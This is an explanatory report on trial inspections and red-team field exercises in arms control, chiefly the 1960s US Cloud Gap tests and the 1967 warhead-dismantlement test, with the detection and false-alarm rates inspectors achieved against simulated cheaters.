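# Trial inspections and field exercises against simulated treaty cheaters

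## What is a trial inspection, and what does it measure?

A trial inspection is a rehearsal of a treaty inspection at a real site. One team, the host, plays the inspected state or runs the inspected site. Another team plays the inspectors, and both follow the rules of a treaty or rules that its drafters are considering. In some trials, called red-team field exercises, the host has orders to cheat, and the inspectors must find out whether and how it did. Many exercises that governments have called trial inspections had no cheater, which limits what anyone can learn from them. The United States ran field tests of inspection methods in the 1960s, and other governments later rehearsed inspections for chemical weapons and for the dismantling of nuclear warheads. An international agreement on AI could use the same method, since its inspectors would also have to find out whether the inspected party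 was cheating.

The planners of a 1967 American field test wrote in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's report, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), that any way of showing an adversary the destruction of one's warheads must convince him, protect the weapon designs and be practical. The first two aims conflict. Inspectors who watch every step of the dismantling can be fairly sure that the object was a warhead, but they will also learn a lot about how to make one. If they are only allowed to look at a closed bomb case, they learn much less and may not be able to tell the bomb from a decent dummy.

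There may be a procedure between the two that both sides could accept, but nobody can find it on paper alone, because too much depends on how good the inspectors are, how inventive the host is and what happens to be in the workshop. Even after four months of field operations, the agency advised another full test, in the actual plants and with the actual weapon types, before any foreign inspector came.

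### What treaties let inspectors see

Planners usually describe a procedure by its access level, a fixed set of things that inspectors may see, measure or handle. Access levels range from outside viewing to full access.

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, at the request of another treaty party. The best-known rules are in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. Under these rules, the accused state may learn the location only 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border, but it then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only with a three-quarters majority (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

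Managed access is the set of rules under which a host lets inspectors in while protecting secrets unrelated to the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may clear papers from desks, shroud equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms that they pick at random. It must also make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding anything forbidden.

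An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only a yes or a no. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries on their joint research, describes one that checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold.

Each of these arrangements has drawbacks. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the proceedings of an expert workshop, reported that managed access mostly serves the host and makes inspectors suspicious when overused, though it is often portrayed as a cure-all. He described a similar problem with the "blinding" software on chemical inspectors' instruments. At its strictest setting, the software shows the chemist only a yes or no, so the chemist cannot tell an exact match from a partial one, or even whether the instrument is working.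 Tucker also noted that no member state had requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years, so rehearsals were the only practice anyone had had.

### Who takes part

Depending on the exercise, the host's orders may be to cooperate fully, to guard its secrets as a real weapons laboratory would, or to cheat. Evasion means concealing, substituting or falsifying something to mislead the inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, lists examples in its glossary, including tampering with surveillance equipment, falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, obstructing inspectors, and borrowing nuclear material from another plant for the duration of the inspection.

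The inspectors' job is only to establish facts. Under the chemical weapons treaty, as Trapp describes it, deciding whether a state has broken its obligations is a political matter, and the Executive Council plays the central part. A trial inspection therefore tests the fact-finding but not the politics that would follow, including the chance that governments ignore a sound finding.

Between the two teams stands the control team, the organisers who know what the host has hidden, enforce the rules and score the result. In the 1967 test, officers at each plant scheduled the inspections, escorted the inspectors, coordinated the evasion that plant staff carried out, and gathered what the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called "true information", against which they compared the inspectors' data. Observers watch without playing. (In a real challenge inspection the word has another sense, since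 the accusing state may name an observer of its own.)

That "true information" later came to be called ground truth. It is the control team's record of what was actually present and what the host did. The control team has to write it down before play starts. Otherwise, after hearing the findings, the host can claim that an odd crate was part of the plan all along, and an inspector can claim to have had doubts about it. Any working site also has discrepancies that nobody planted, such as a mislabelled drum or a scale that reads wrong. Without a prior record, the control team cannot tell whether an inspector who flags one has caught the cheat or accused an honest host. The team also has to correct the record during play, since staff may botch or forget a planned substitution.

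Civil emergency planners work the same way. Oregon's template for a *Controller/Evaluator Handbook* has a place for the "scenario ground truth", so that everyone who runs or scores the drill starts from one version of events. The *Emergency Services Sector-Specific Tabletop Exercise Program Controller/Evaluator Handbook* (2024), a template from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is for controllers and evaluators only, to keep that version from the players. A leak would do more harm in an inspection exercise than in a fire drill, because an inspector who already knows that the third batch contains a fake can't be tested on finding it.

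### Four kinds of exercise

Writers on verification use words like "exercise" and "trial" loosely, for activities that yield quite different evidence.

In a tabletop game, people sit in a room and talk through a scenario. At a workshop that Tucker held and reported on, 28 experts from eight countries talked through a challenge inspection of a chemical complex in an invented country, the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon, taking in turn the view of the accuser, the accused, the inspectors and the press. The scenario called for thirty inspectors, but airlines had only ten free seats per flight. Tucker held the workshop because earlier trial challenge inspections had all used teams of roughly ten, and a tabletop game can cheaply simulate an inspection that would be expensive to stage on the ground. Such a game exposes gaps in the rules and disputes over authority, but it cannot show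 whether inspectors would find cheating, because the cheating exists only on paper and there is no real site to search.

A rehearsal with an honest host takes place on the ground, under realistic security, with no planted violation. In 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment under a fictional treaty. Their British hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help, but they were not told to cheat. Norway and the United Kingdom found that fire and explosives regulations take up inspectors' time and disrupt their plans, which people learn only by walking through a real building. With no violation to detect, such a rehearsal cannot produce a detection rate, but it can produce false alarms, since any accusation is wrong by design. False alarms are a useful result that organisers could record more often than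 they seem to.

A field exercise with a planted violation adds a simulated cheater. Only this kind of exercise tests the whole procedure, including the people, against someone who is trying to defeat it. It also produces scores. In the 1967 weapons test, inspectors judged 49 percent of the items correctly at the lowest access level and 81 percent at the highest. Such scores apply only to the evasion methods that the host tried with the time and money it had. They will be too high if the host put little effort into its evasion plan, and they may be too low if the planners knew the inspectors' manual by heart, since a real violator would have to guess what the inspectors will do.

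Some trials test a single instrument or laboratory step separately from the rest of the inspection. Norway and the United Kingdom tested their information barrier on plutonium samples of known composition to estimate its rates of false positives and false negatives in a laboratory. Scientists can repeat such measurements many times, which lets them estimate an error rate far more precisely than they could in any field exercise. These tests can also include a cheater, such as a technician who swaps the sample. But even a flawless detector is no help if the host swapped the object before it reached the detector, and the two governments said their remaining challenge was to interpret results from an unknown item in a working facility.

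Strictly speaking, only exercises at a real site are trial inspections. Tabletop games and instrument tests belong in the same discussion because planners use them to prepare a field exercise or to explain why it went wrong.

### The four measures

The detection rate is the share of real violations that inspectors correctly call violations. The false alarm rate is the share of honest items or sites that they wrongly call violations. As fractions:

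detection rate = violations called violations ÷ all violations

false alarm rate = honest items called violations ÷ all honest items

Neither is useful without the other, as an invented example shows. A host presents ten containers and declares that each holds a warhead. According to the control team's record, seven do and three hold dummies. Three inspectors each judge all ten. Anna calls everything fake, Boris calls everything real, and Clara takes measurements and judges each container separately.

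| Inspector | Dummies called fake | Warheads called fake | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Boris | 0 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Clara | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 67% | 14% | 80% |

On detection rate alone Anna wins, and she never opened her toolbox. Her calls carry no information, because she is exactly as likely to say "fake" in front of a warhead as in front of a dummy. Clara is nearly five times as likely to say it in front of a dummy (67 percent against 14), so her word should move whoever hears it. The last column holds a trap of its own. Boris gets 70 percent of his calls right without looking, simply because most of the containers are honest. A share of correct calls, which is the form of the 1967 figures above, mixes both sorts of error, and a reader has to ask how they split. (With three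 dummies, one lucky guess also moves the detection rate by 33 points, and how much an alarm proves depends on how common cheating is in the first place.)

A detection rate is the result a team actually achieved in a trial. It is easily confused with the detection probability that the IAEA uses in planning and with the inspectors' own sense of certainty. The IAEA's detection probability is a target for deciding how much checking to do. For example, its inspectors may set out to verify fresh fuel with a 50 percent chance of catching gross defects. The researchers at King's College London who worked with Norway and the United Kingdom distinguished confidence, a judgement from evidence, from trust, a positive expectation about the other side's motives. The two governments warned that a team that gets on well with its hosts may mistake trust for confidence. Convincing the inspectors was an explicit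 and reasonable objective of the 1967 test, but a good forgery can convince them too, and only the ground truth shows whether they were right.

For the host, a trial inspection measures how many secrets the inspectors could have learned. The inspectors can't make this count alone, because they may not recognise a secret when they see one. In 1967, classification specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons plants, watched every inspection for this purpose. AEC staff concluded that jigs, fixtures, handling equipment and shipping containers had revealed sensitive design information. A host worried about its warheads might not think to cover these items. A plain count is a rough measure because it gives a trivial dimension the same weight as a design principle, and it leaves out unclassified facts that would help a foreign weapons designer who put them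 together.

The last measure is cost or disruption, meaning the staff time, money and production lost while inspectors are in the building. The 1967 test took about 43 man-years of direct effort. Its inspectors were not allowed to interfere with normal production, so the organisers hung curtains, put up barriers and scheduled inspections around the plants' work. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors who watch the exits of a challenged site may not unreasonably hamper or delay its normal operation. If a trial achieves a good detection rate by shutting a plant for a month, hosts are unlikely to accept the procedure it tested.

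## What did the field tests of the 1960s set out to learn?

American officials began testing inspections in the field because they did not know how much inspection a disarmament treaty would need. In 1962 William Foster, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), headed an Inspection Study Group with members from the Defense Department, the AEC, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the president's science office. According to the State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group*, the members believed that existing technology could support an inspection system, but that much was unknown about how well it would work. They wanted field tests to find the least inspection that would serve each aim of a treaty, and then the least access that inspectors would need. They suspected that their own designs called for too much inspection, since the methods overlapped and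 many were more thorough than a real treaty would require.

One of those designs was zonal inspection, a kind of sampling. A state would declare its arms, and inspectors would search one selected zone instead of the whole country. Once the inspectors announced a zone, the state could truck illegal weapons out before they arrived, so by far the largest group of inspectors would have to watch transport. The study group suggested stopping traffic out of the zone for a few hours, with aircraft checking, and wanted research on how to monitor transport with fewer people. Desk studies could not show how many trucks would get past the inspectors.

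### A joint project on a small budget

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and the Defense Department set up Project Cloud Gap to run the tests. ACDA's administrative history of the Johnson years dates the project to 1962, when it was still recruiting staff. *Project CLOUD GAP*, by the Federation of American Scientists, gives 1963, the year of the first field test.

The Defense Department was an obvious partner, because a treaty would limit its soldiers, bases and aircraft. It could also lend people to play the inspectors. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, all but one of the officers the department lent for Field Test 34, the 1967 weapons test described in the next section, were on active duty. Borrowing officers made staffing easier, but it meant that Americans were inspecting American sites, and they probably knew more about what they were looking at than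 a foreign team would have.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and the Defense Department jointly chaired the steering committee that directed the work. ACDA called the budget "very modest" and the staff "very limited", and wrote that the choice of early tests depended largely on practical matters, including the need to get some experience. The Defense Department seems to have paid for its own soldiers, equipment and bases during the partnership, since ACDA had to start reimbursing it when the partnership ended.

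The first test plans assumed general and complete disarmament, then official American policy. By the end of 1963, after the partial test ban and the Moscow hotline, ACDA expected a long series of smaller agreements instead. The tests changed accordingly. Four dealt with limits on conventional forces, and others with a freeze on strategic missiles, a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the destruction of warheads to free their uranium for peaceful use.

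Around the end of 1968, ACDA counted seven completed tests and two still in progress.

| Test | Time and place | What inspectors or testers examined | Simulated cheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-3 | October 1963 to March 1964, Fort Hood, Texas | Armoured vehicles on an army base | None mentioned |
| CG-12 | April to May 1964 | A large movement of troops and supplies | No, the army moved openly |
| CG-9A | September 1964 to March 1965, four missile plants | Missile production and shipments | Yes |
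| FT-4 | May to June 1966, five army bases | Size of ground forces | None mentioned |
| CG-13 | Reports dated 1967, sixteen airfields | Size of tactical air forces | None mentioned |
| FT-1A | January to May 1967, Arizona and Nevada | Traces of underground nuclear tests | None mentioned |
| FT-34 | Summer 1967, four AEC plants | Whether real warheads were being destroyed | Yes |
| FT-15 (First Look) | June to September 1968, southern England | Ground and air forces in a whole region | Planned |
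| FT-45 | From 1968 | Whether a sensor's data link resists tampering | Planned, against the link |

The test numbers run up to 45, but only nine tests reached the field, so planners presumably numbered many ideas that they later dropped or postponed. A test marked "None mentioned" may still have included evasion, because ACDA described most tests in only a paragraph. But ACDA did mention evasion for the missile plants and for Field Test 34, so it is best to treat the others as rehearsals with an honest host until their full reports show otherwise.

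### Counting tanks and aircraft

The first test, at Fort Hood, was mostly a way to learn how to run such tests. Teams of four inspectors lived on the base for five months and counted armoured vehicles, with fairly free access to the site. A separate phase tried aerial photography. The test mainly produced a manual of procedures for resident inspectors, which was a reasonable result for a first attempt but offered little insight into catching a cheat.

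In CG-12, inspectors watched the army move men and material ahead of a major exercise. They had seven ground observation posts, 41 reconnaissance flights and some light aircraft and helicopters, and they placed teams in cities, at airfields and along an invented border. The weather and terrain were close to ideal, and the army made no attempt to hide. If a team missed the movement under these conditions, it would certainly miss a concealed one, but detecting it would not show that the team could detect a movement that was concealed or took place in bad weather.

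Later tests compared inspection methods. In FT-4, ground teams, air teams and combined teams made intermittent visits to barracks and training areas. CG-13 covered four bases of the Tactical Air Command and twelve other airfields that could support its aircraft. The five experiments in CG-13 used resident teams, occasional visits to undeclared sites, aerial observers, aerial photographs and unattended sensors. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency claimed that the four tests on conventional forces gave the first quantitative measurements of inspection techniques, which had previously been judged subjectively.

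Under a treaty that limits troops, inspectors estimate the size of an army and compare it with a ceiling, rather than deciding whether something is real or fake, as they would with a warhead. The size of their error therefore matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ceiling is 30,000 soldiers and the inspectors' estimates are typically wrong by 3,000 in either direction. The error would hide an extra battalion of 800, but an extra 15,000 soldiers would stand out. Whether the method is good enough depends on how much cheating a government will tolerate. If it accuses the host whenever an estimate is slightly over the ceiling, it will also accuse many honest hosts.

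ACDA did not print the measurements in its history. It classified the main reports on these tests as Confidential and marked some of the supporting volumes for official use only. The report on Field Test 34 is easier to find because the Federation of American Scientists obtained a copy (Aftergood, 2005, *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*). This helps explain why people who write or talk about Cloud Gap today mostly focus on that test.

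### Cheating at the missile factories

CG-9A was the first Cloud Gap test in which ACDA recorded a simulated cheater. In 1964 the United States was considering a freeze on the number and type of strategic nuclear delivery vehicles, the missiles and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. To check a freeze on production, inspectors would need to know what the factories were making. The testers sent teams to four major American missile plants for about six months, and the plants tried to deceive both the teams watching production and those watching shipments.

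The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency varied the conditions as in an experiment. Inspectors used three types of procedure with several degrees of access, and inspected either continuously or once a month. Production teams had one to seven members, and shipment teams had six to fourteen. The planners also wanted to know how much it helped to have a declaration from the plant to check against.

The most useful question was whether inspectors could detect cheating from outside the plant. At the lower access levels, they were restricted to the perimeter, or to the perimeter and the area around the loading buildings. A missile is large and has to leave the factory, so a team at the gate might catch illegal shipments without seeing the production line. That would let the host keep nearly all of its industrial secrets. Otherwise, a freeze would require inspectors on the factory floor, which governments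 would find much harder to accept.

The agency finished its reports on CG-9A in 1966, and they were also Confidential. By 1968 its officials had largely moved on from freezing production and were more interested in freezing the characteristics of missiles, which inspectors would check at flight tests and launch sites. The factory results were therefore mostly no longer relevant to policymakers.

### Searching for underground explosions

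The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because the two sides could not agree on how to check for them. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven automatic seismic stations and seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three stations. Negotiators were arguing over the number of inspections without good evidence of what a single inspection could find.

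FT-1A was an attempt to learn how well different search techniques could detect signs of an explosion. From January to May 1967, teams worked near Fort Huachuca in Arizona and near Mercury in Nevada, next to the American nuclear test site. They looked for visible signs from the ground and the air, and sampled the atmosphere and soil gas for radioactive material. The agency reported that the test gave it information on how effective each technique was, but in its history it did not say how often the searchers succeeded.

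A follow-up field test used Project Rulison, an underground nuclear explosion that the United States set off on 10 September 1969 as part of its research into peaceful uses. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Annual Report to Congress* (1970), the test measured the effects on the surface and was to continue for several months to see whether radioactive gas reached it. The government had published the exact location and depth in advance, so the test could show what traces an explosion leaves but not whether inspectors would find the site within a search area, especially if the host had cleaned it up.

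The importance of these tests depended on how well distant seismic stations could tell earthquakes from explosions, which was in dispute. Adrian Fisher, the American negotiator in Geneva, said in 1969 that the stations could not clearly do so for explosions of up to tens of kilotons. Sweden's representative argued that more powerful stations and better exchange of data would make on-site inspection unnecessary. The Soviet Union accepted an exchange of data but no international inspection on its territory, so it would not have allowed the inspections being tested even if they were needed.

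### Exercise First Look

First Look, also called Cloud Gap 15, was the first of these tests outside the United States. Lord Chalfont, a British Foreign Office minister, announced it to the House of Lords in April 1967. According to Hansard (1967), the record of parliamentary debates, the British and American governments would imagine an agreement that limited conventional land and air forces. British units already stationed in the area would play the host, with their personnel and equipment subject to the limit, and the inspection teams would play an international inspectorate. Chalfont gave no figure for the limit and said the exercise was unrelated to any current proposal. Britain had followed Cloud Gap since 1965 and sent a liaison officer.

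Chalfont expected the host to cheat. When another peer worried about how it would look if one side hid weapons while the other searched for them, he answered that this was the whole object. The governments wanted to show sceptics that cheating was extremely difficult, and he thought the only way to find out whether it was true was to have one side cheat and see whether the other caught it. This is a sound argument for simulating a cheater, but the aim is a little worrying, because organisers who hope to prove that cheating is difficult have a reason to make the inspectors' job easier, for instance by giving the host a weak evasion plan.

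He could not yet say which tricks the host would use, or whether they would include hidden nuclear weapons, because the two governments were still working out the details. ACDA's later summary of the test did not describe any evasion. The plans for First Look therefore included cheating, but it is uncertain what the British units actually did to mislead anyone.

The exercise ran from June to September 1968 around Salisbury Plain. *Eagle eyes look for illegal arms* (Horeb, 1968), a report for the military newspaper *European Stars and Stripes*, described it after seven weeks. Two-man crews, an American with the instruments and a British driver, checked the movements of 30,000 British troops across 2,000 square miles. They carried cameras, binoculars, tape recorders and infrared detectors, and analysts worked through what the crews collected. A British brigadier, Paul Ward, led the exercise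 from an air base at Greenham Common.

Earlier tests had mostly measured one inspection method at a time. In First Look, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, planners combined methods into "subsystems", and each subsystem inspected the entire area independently. The methods included observers at the sites, observers who stayed outside them, reconnaissance aircraft and unmanned sensors. Combining methods was a better test of how a treaty would work, because inspectors under one would use one source to check another. For example, if an aerial photograph showed that a vehicle park had filled up, an observer on the ground could find out why. Planners could also compare a mix that kept inspectors outside the bases with one that let them in, since both would face the same forces.

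The organisers also used First Look as a demonstration. Representatives of twelve NATO countries spent three days with the teams, and the governments invited members of the Geneva disarmament conference to send observers in mid-August. Czechoslovakia, which Soviet-led troops invaded later that month, was the only one of the five Eastern bloc members that had formally accepted, according to Horeb.

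A spokesman told Horeb that the exercise had already shown that inspectors could check a treaty without large numbers of men or a lot of obtrusive equipment. This is the closest thing to a result that the organisers announced at the time, but it deserves little weight. Six weeks of testing remained, and the spokesman said that more detailed conclusions would come later. He also gave no detection or false alarm rates, so his claim doesn't establish whether a small team that covers a large area quickly would also find most of the tanks.

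Members of Parliament asked for the findings, but in October 1968 the minister Fred Mulley said that analysts were still working on the data and that it was too soon for conclusions (Hansard 1968). Three weeks later an MP asked him to publish the findings as a White Paper, an official government report. Mulley replied that he wished to make the results widely known and would consider how to do it (Hansard 1968). The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency completed a final report in 1969, but its annual report to Congress gave First Look two sentences and no figures. It is unclear whether either government ever published the detection rates.

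### How Cloud Gap ended, and who used its results

According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), Cloud Gap ended because Congress required the Defense Department to withdraw, through the Defense appropriations bill for fiscal year 1968. The agency and the department had made a new working agreement on 26 July 1967, and it ended seven weeks later, on 13 September. The project then became ACDA's Field Operations Division. A popular story is that the project ended after a helicopter crashed during a mock inspection and killed several members of the team. There may well have been a crash, since observers did use helicopters in at least one test.

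ACDA's account of the field tests does not mention a crash, but the agency might have had reasons to leave one out. The stronger evidence is that the new division ran First Look the following summer, with thousands of soldiers and with aircraft overhead, which would be unlikely if a fatal flight had stopped the programme.

The loss of its partner made the work more expensive for ACDA, which now had to pay the Defense Department for equipment, facilities and the wages of the soldiers who helped. Partly to save money, the division worked on a computer model called VISTA (Visual Inspection Simulation Techniques for Analysis). Its staff planned to compare the model's results with those of the field tests, then use it to simulate conditions they had not tested on the ground. The comparison was essential because, without it, the model's results would rest only on its makers' guesses about how good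 inspectors were.

The division also began FT-45, a test of a tamper-resistant link for sending data from unmanned sensors at nuclear plants. Specialists would study the link for weaknesses, then try to exploit them in a simulated nuclear environment. Most of the larger field exercises seem to have lacked a simulated attacker of this kind.

Meanwhile, ACDA's researchers were changing their minds about inspection. In their early studies, they had assumed that inspectors on the ground would provide all the assurance a treaty needed, without relying on each country's own intelligence. But such inspections needed so much access that the researchers doubted governments would accept them. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, said that the United States might have to depend on its own means to verify limits on strategic weapons.

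Strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In its report to Congress, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that its research had greatly helped it prepare, but it did not single out any field test. Under the proposal behind Field Test 34, the United States and the Soviet Union would have inspected each other. After Moscow refused, Washington revised the proposal in April 1969 to let the IAEA do the checking, but Moscow rejected that too.

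First Look came closest to being used. ACDA told Congress that the results had been useful in NATO's studies of mutual force reductions in Central Europe, where a treaty would have limited the same kinds of forces that the inspectors had counted on Salisbury Plain. By the end of 1969, NATO ministers had asked for detailed plans, but there was not yet a negotiation in which to present the results to the Soviet side.

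## Could inspectors tell real nuclear weapons from fakes in 1967?

In Field Test 34, between June and October 1967, American officers inspected 72 objects that their hosts had declared to be nuclear weapons. Forty were real and 32 were fake. Inspectors who could see only the outside of the objects caught 3 percent of the fakes. With X-ray plates they caught 62 percent, but that level of access also exposed more than three times as many secrets at the plants.

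The test grew out of an American offer to the Soviet Union. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the United States would transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000. Soviet diplomats objected that this was not disarmament. In response, Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, proposed in September 1965 that both countries get the material by destroying nuclear weapons, and demonstrate that they had done so.

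A host could cheat on such a deal by dismantling fake weapons and keeping its real ones, or by handing over less uranium than it declared, and the testers tried both.

### Weapons, teams and access levels

The real weapons were bombs and missile warheads of five types that the AEC was about to retire anyway. The testers mixed them with four types of fake to make four identical batches of 18 objects, ten real and eight fake. No single plant could dismantle the objects and process all the materials, so the parts of each batch went to different plants. Workers at Pantex in Texas took the objects apart and burned the explosives. Rocky Flats in Colorado recovered the plutonium, and the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recovered the uranium. The cases and most other parts went to Paducah in Kentucky, where workers smelted some, buried others and stored the rest.

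Inspectors toured each plant before and after a batch went through. They examined the objects before disassembly, watched the burning, looked at the leftover parts and followed the laboratory analysis of the recovered metal, but they never saw the disassembly. The 26 inspectors worked in two groups of 13, and each group followed two of the batches. Each group had a chief inspector, two teams of two and two teams of four, so that the testers could see whether larger teams did better.

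The main judgement, real or fake, came at Pantex. The testers tried four access levels there, each of which included everything in the level before it:

- **Outside view.** Inspectors measured the object and recorded its weight and centre of gravity. Tape covered the identification markings and the access doors.
- **Open doors.** They could also look in through the access doors and pass a Geiger counter over the surface to find where the radioactive material was.
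- **Radiation instruments.** They could also take photographs, check for plutonium with a neutron counter, and use a gamma spectrometer to identify the radioactive material.
- **X-ray plates.** They could also study X-ray pictures of the interior.

All four fakes contained some fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion, so radioactivity alone would not show that an object was real. The testers designed three to fail, each at a different level of inspection. A practice bomb had its radioactive material in the wrong place and a bare interior, which inspectors should notice once the doors were open. A dummy artillery shell contained the wrong material, which the gamma spectrometer should reveal. A training version of a real bomb had a steel weight in place of one stage of the weapon, which should be obvious on an X-ray plate. The testers refitted the fourth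 fake, a training warhead from an army missile called the Hawk, to resemble an advanced nuclear warhead, and they expected it to pass at every level.

Inspectors had to call an object real unless they could give evidence against it. A treaty would probably work much the same way, since a government that accuses another of faking its disarmament has to say why. The rule tends to lower the false alarm rate, but it also lowers the detection rate, because an inspector who suspects a bomb is fake but has no evidence must call it real.

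### What the inspectors caught

The table shows the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's reported results for each level. The fifth column is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Someone who guesses would score about zero, however often he says "fake", and a perfect inspector would score 100.

| Access level | Fakes caught | Real weapons called real | False alarm rate | Detection rate minus false alarm rate | Classified items exposed |
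|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside view | 3% | 85% | 15% | −12 points | 34 |
| Open doors | 40% | 90% | 10% | 30 points | 41 |
| Radiation instruments | 53% | 92% | 8% | 45 points | 60 |
| X-ray plates | 62% | 95% | 5% | 57 points | 112 |

The first value is negative because inspectors with only an outside view accused 15 percent of the real weapons and 3 percent of the fakes. The testers had built the fakes to look right from outside, so the inspectors had almost nothing to find, and the agency concluded that many of their calls were mostly guesses. The higher rate for real weapons is therefore unlikely to reflect a consistent tendency to mistake them for fakes.

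The sample was also small. The agency printed percentages, which are consistent with 32 judgments of fakes and 40 of real weapons at each level. If those counts are right, the inspectors made seven accusations from the outside view, and six were wrong. A few different guesses would have brought the score to zero, so it is best read as showing no ability to tell fakes from real weapons.

Officers judging from the outside were right 49 percent of the time, less often than if they had called every object real. That would have made them right 56 percent of the time, because ten of the 18 objects in each batch were real.

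Opening the doors and allowing a Geiger counter made the biggest difference, 42 points. The radiation instruments added 15 and the X-ray plates another 12. With X-ray plates, inspectors were about twelve times as likely to accuse a fake as a real weapon, so an accusation was good evidence of a fake. But they still missed more than a third of the fakes, and no team at any level judged a whole batch correctly. The best team got 17 of 18 objects right, and the worst got 7.

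The planners had predicted that inspectors would catch none of the fakes from outside, then 25, 50 and 75 percent as access increased, and that they would never call a real weapon a fake. The teams did better than predicted with open doors and worse with X-ray plates. Some plates were hard to read because heavy shielding hid the interior or because the images of many components overlapped. Some inspectors could read a normal gamma spectrum but could not interpret an unusual one.

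Practice may explain part of the improvement from level to level. Each group saw two identical batches, and teams in one group spent an average of 26 minutes on each object in the first batch but only 16 in the second. The agency noticed that teams recorded more classified details at a higher level when they had already worked at a lower one. Earlier work may also have helped them spot fakes, since an inspector who has seen the practice bomb once knows what to look for. Real inspectors would gain experience too, but a sensible cheater would not show them the same fakes twice.

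Teams of four caught 45 percent of the fakes and teams of two caught 34 percent. The agency considered this difference unimportant next to the effect of access. The data could hardly support a stronger claim about team size, since the larger teams caught 62 percent of the fakes with X-ray plates but 75 percent with radiation instruments alone, probably by chance.

### Why the average flatters the inspectors

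Each detection rate in the table is an average over four fakes of very different quality, and the testers chose the mix. The inspectors would probably have looked excellent at every level above the outside view if the testers had built only practice bombs, and might have caught nothing if they had built only Hawk warheads.

A real cheater would have no reason to use a mix of fakes; it would build its best one and present only that. Suppose inspectors with X-ray plates had performed exactly as the planners predicted, never catching the Hawk but always catching the other three fakes. They would have averaged 75 percent across the four types, but would have had no chance of catching a host that used only Hawks.

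The inspectors' success rate against the hardest fake can't be determined from their actual average of 62 percent. It could have been 62 percent, if all four types were equally hard, or zero, if they caught the other three 83 percent of the time. In its summary volume, the agency did not break the catches down by type, though a negotiator would need the rate for the hardest fake more than any other number from the test.

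Inspecting more objects may not help much either. Inspectors who miss a fake through bad luck or carelessness may catch the next copy, but they will miss every copy if nothing they are allowed to see distinguishes it from a real weapon.

The host would need to know which of its fakes was most convincing. It could find out as the Americans had, by trying them on its own officers at home.

### Full access, on paper

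None of the field teams could watch workers take a weapon apart. To estimate how much this would help, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran a paper exercise after the field operations. Five teams of three specialists from AEC laboratories received a booklet about the nine types of object in the test. It listed what inspectors would learn at each of the four access levels and at a fifth level, full access, which would let them watch the entire disassembly, measure the components and take samples. With full access, all the teams' judgments were correct.

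This evidence is weaker than it sounds because someone else had already gathered the information in the booklet, and no host was there to hide or switch anything. Nobody tried full access in the field. When the organisers asked the specialists how sure they were, some were only 99 percent convinced, because a critical dimension could be off by too little for inspectors to notice but enough to keep a weapon from exploding with its full force.

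The paper exercise is more useful for comparing the specialists with the officers. Averaged over two ways of scoring, the specialists caught 8 percent of the fakes from the outside view, 23 percent with open doors, 23 percent with radiation instruments and 58 percent with X-ray plates. They almost never called a real weapon a fake. Although they knew more about weapon design, the specialists caught far fewer fakes than the officers did with open doors and with radiation instruments. Perhaps the officers benefited from standing next to the object and choosing where to point the instrument. They may also have been more willing to call an object a fake, since they raised more false alarms.

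Von Hippel (1990), in *The 1969 ACDA study on warhead dismantlement*, summarised the final report after the government had declassified most of it. His table gives 0, 20, 20 and 55 percent as the rates at which ordinary inspectors caught fakes. In the final report, these are the specialists' results in the paper exercise, when they could use only data from the field test. The table therefore makes the officers look worse at catching fakes than they were.

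### Cheating in the laboratory

After the weapons were dismantled, inspectors either watched the plant's technicians measure the amount and purity of the recovered uranium and plutonium or, where safety rules allowed, took the measurements themselves. In both cases they used the host's laboratory. The host deceived them by altering or exchanging materials and by making instruments give false readings. For uranium, the host aimed to make a sample appear to contain about 2 percent more uranium-235 than it did.

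Inspectors performed or watched 504 operations on samples, and the host tampered with 187 of them. The inspectors detected seven, or 4 percent.

| Exercise | Operations with tampering | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium at Rocky Flats | 48 | 3 |
| Uranium at Oak Ridge | 32 | 0 |
| Special uranium exercise, military inspectors | 95 | 4 |
| Special uranium exercise, professional scientists | 12 | 0 |
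| Total | 187 | 7 |

Most of these detections had little to do with skill. Three came from one team, after an instrument the host had modified broke down and gave a reading that did not match what the inspectors could see in their sample. Another came when a technician, not realizing it mattered, told a supervisor in front of the inspectors that someone had changed part of an instrument the night before. The host fixed the instrument and briefed its technicians more thoroughly, and the inspectors did not catch those tricks again. The three detections at Rocky Flats took more skill. The inspectors noticed two attempts to switch materials inside the sealed boxes where technicians handle plutonium, and they once correctly estimated the impurities the host had added.

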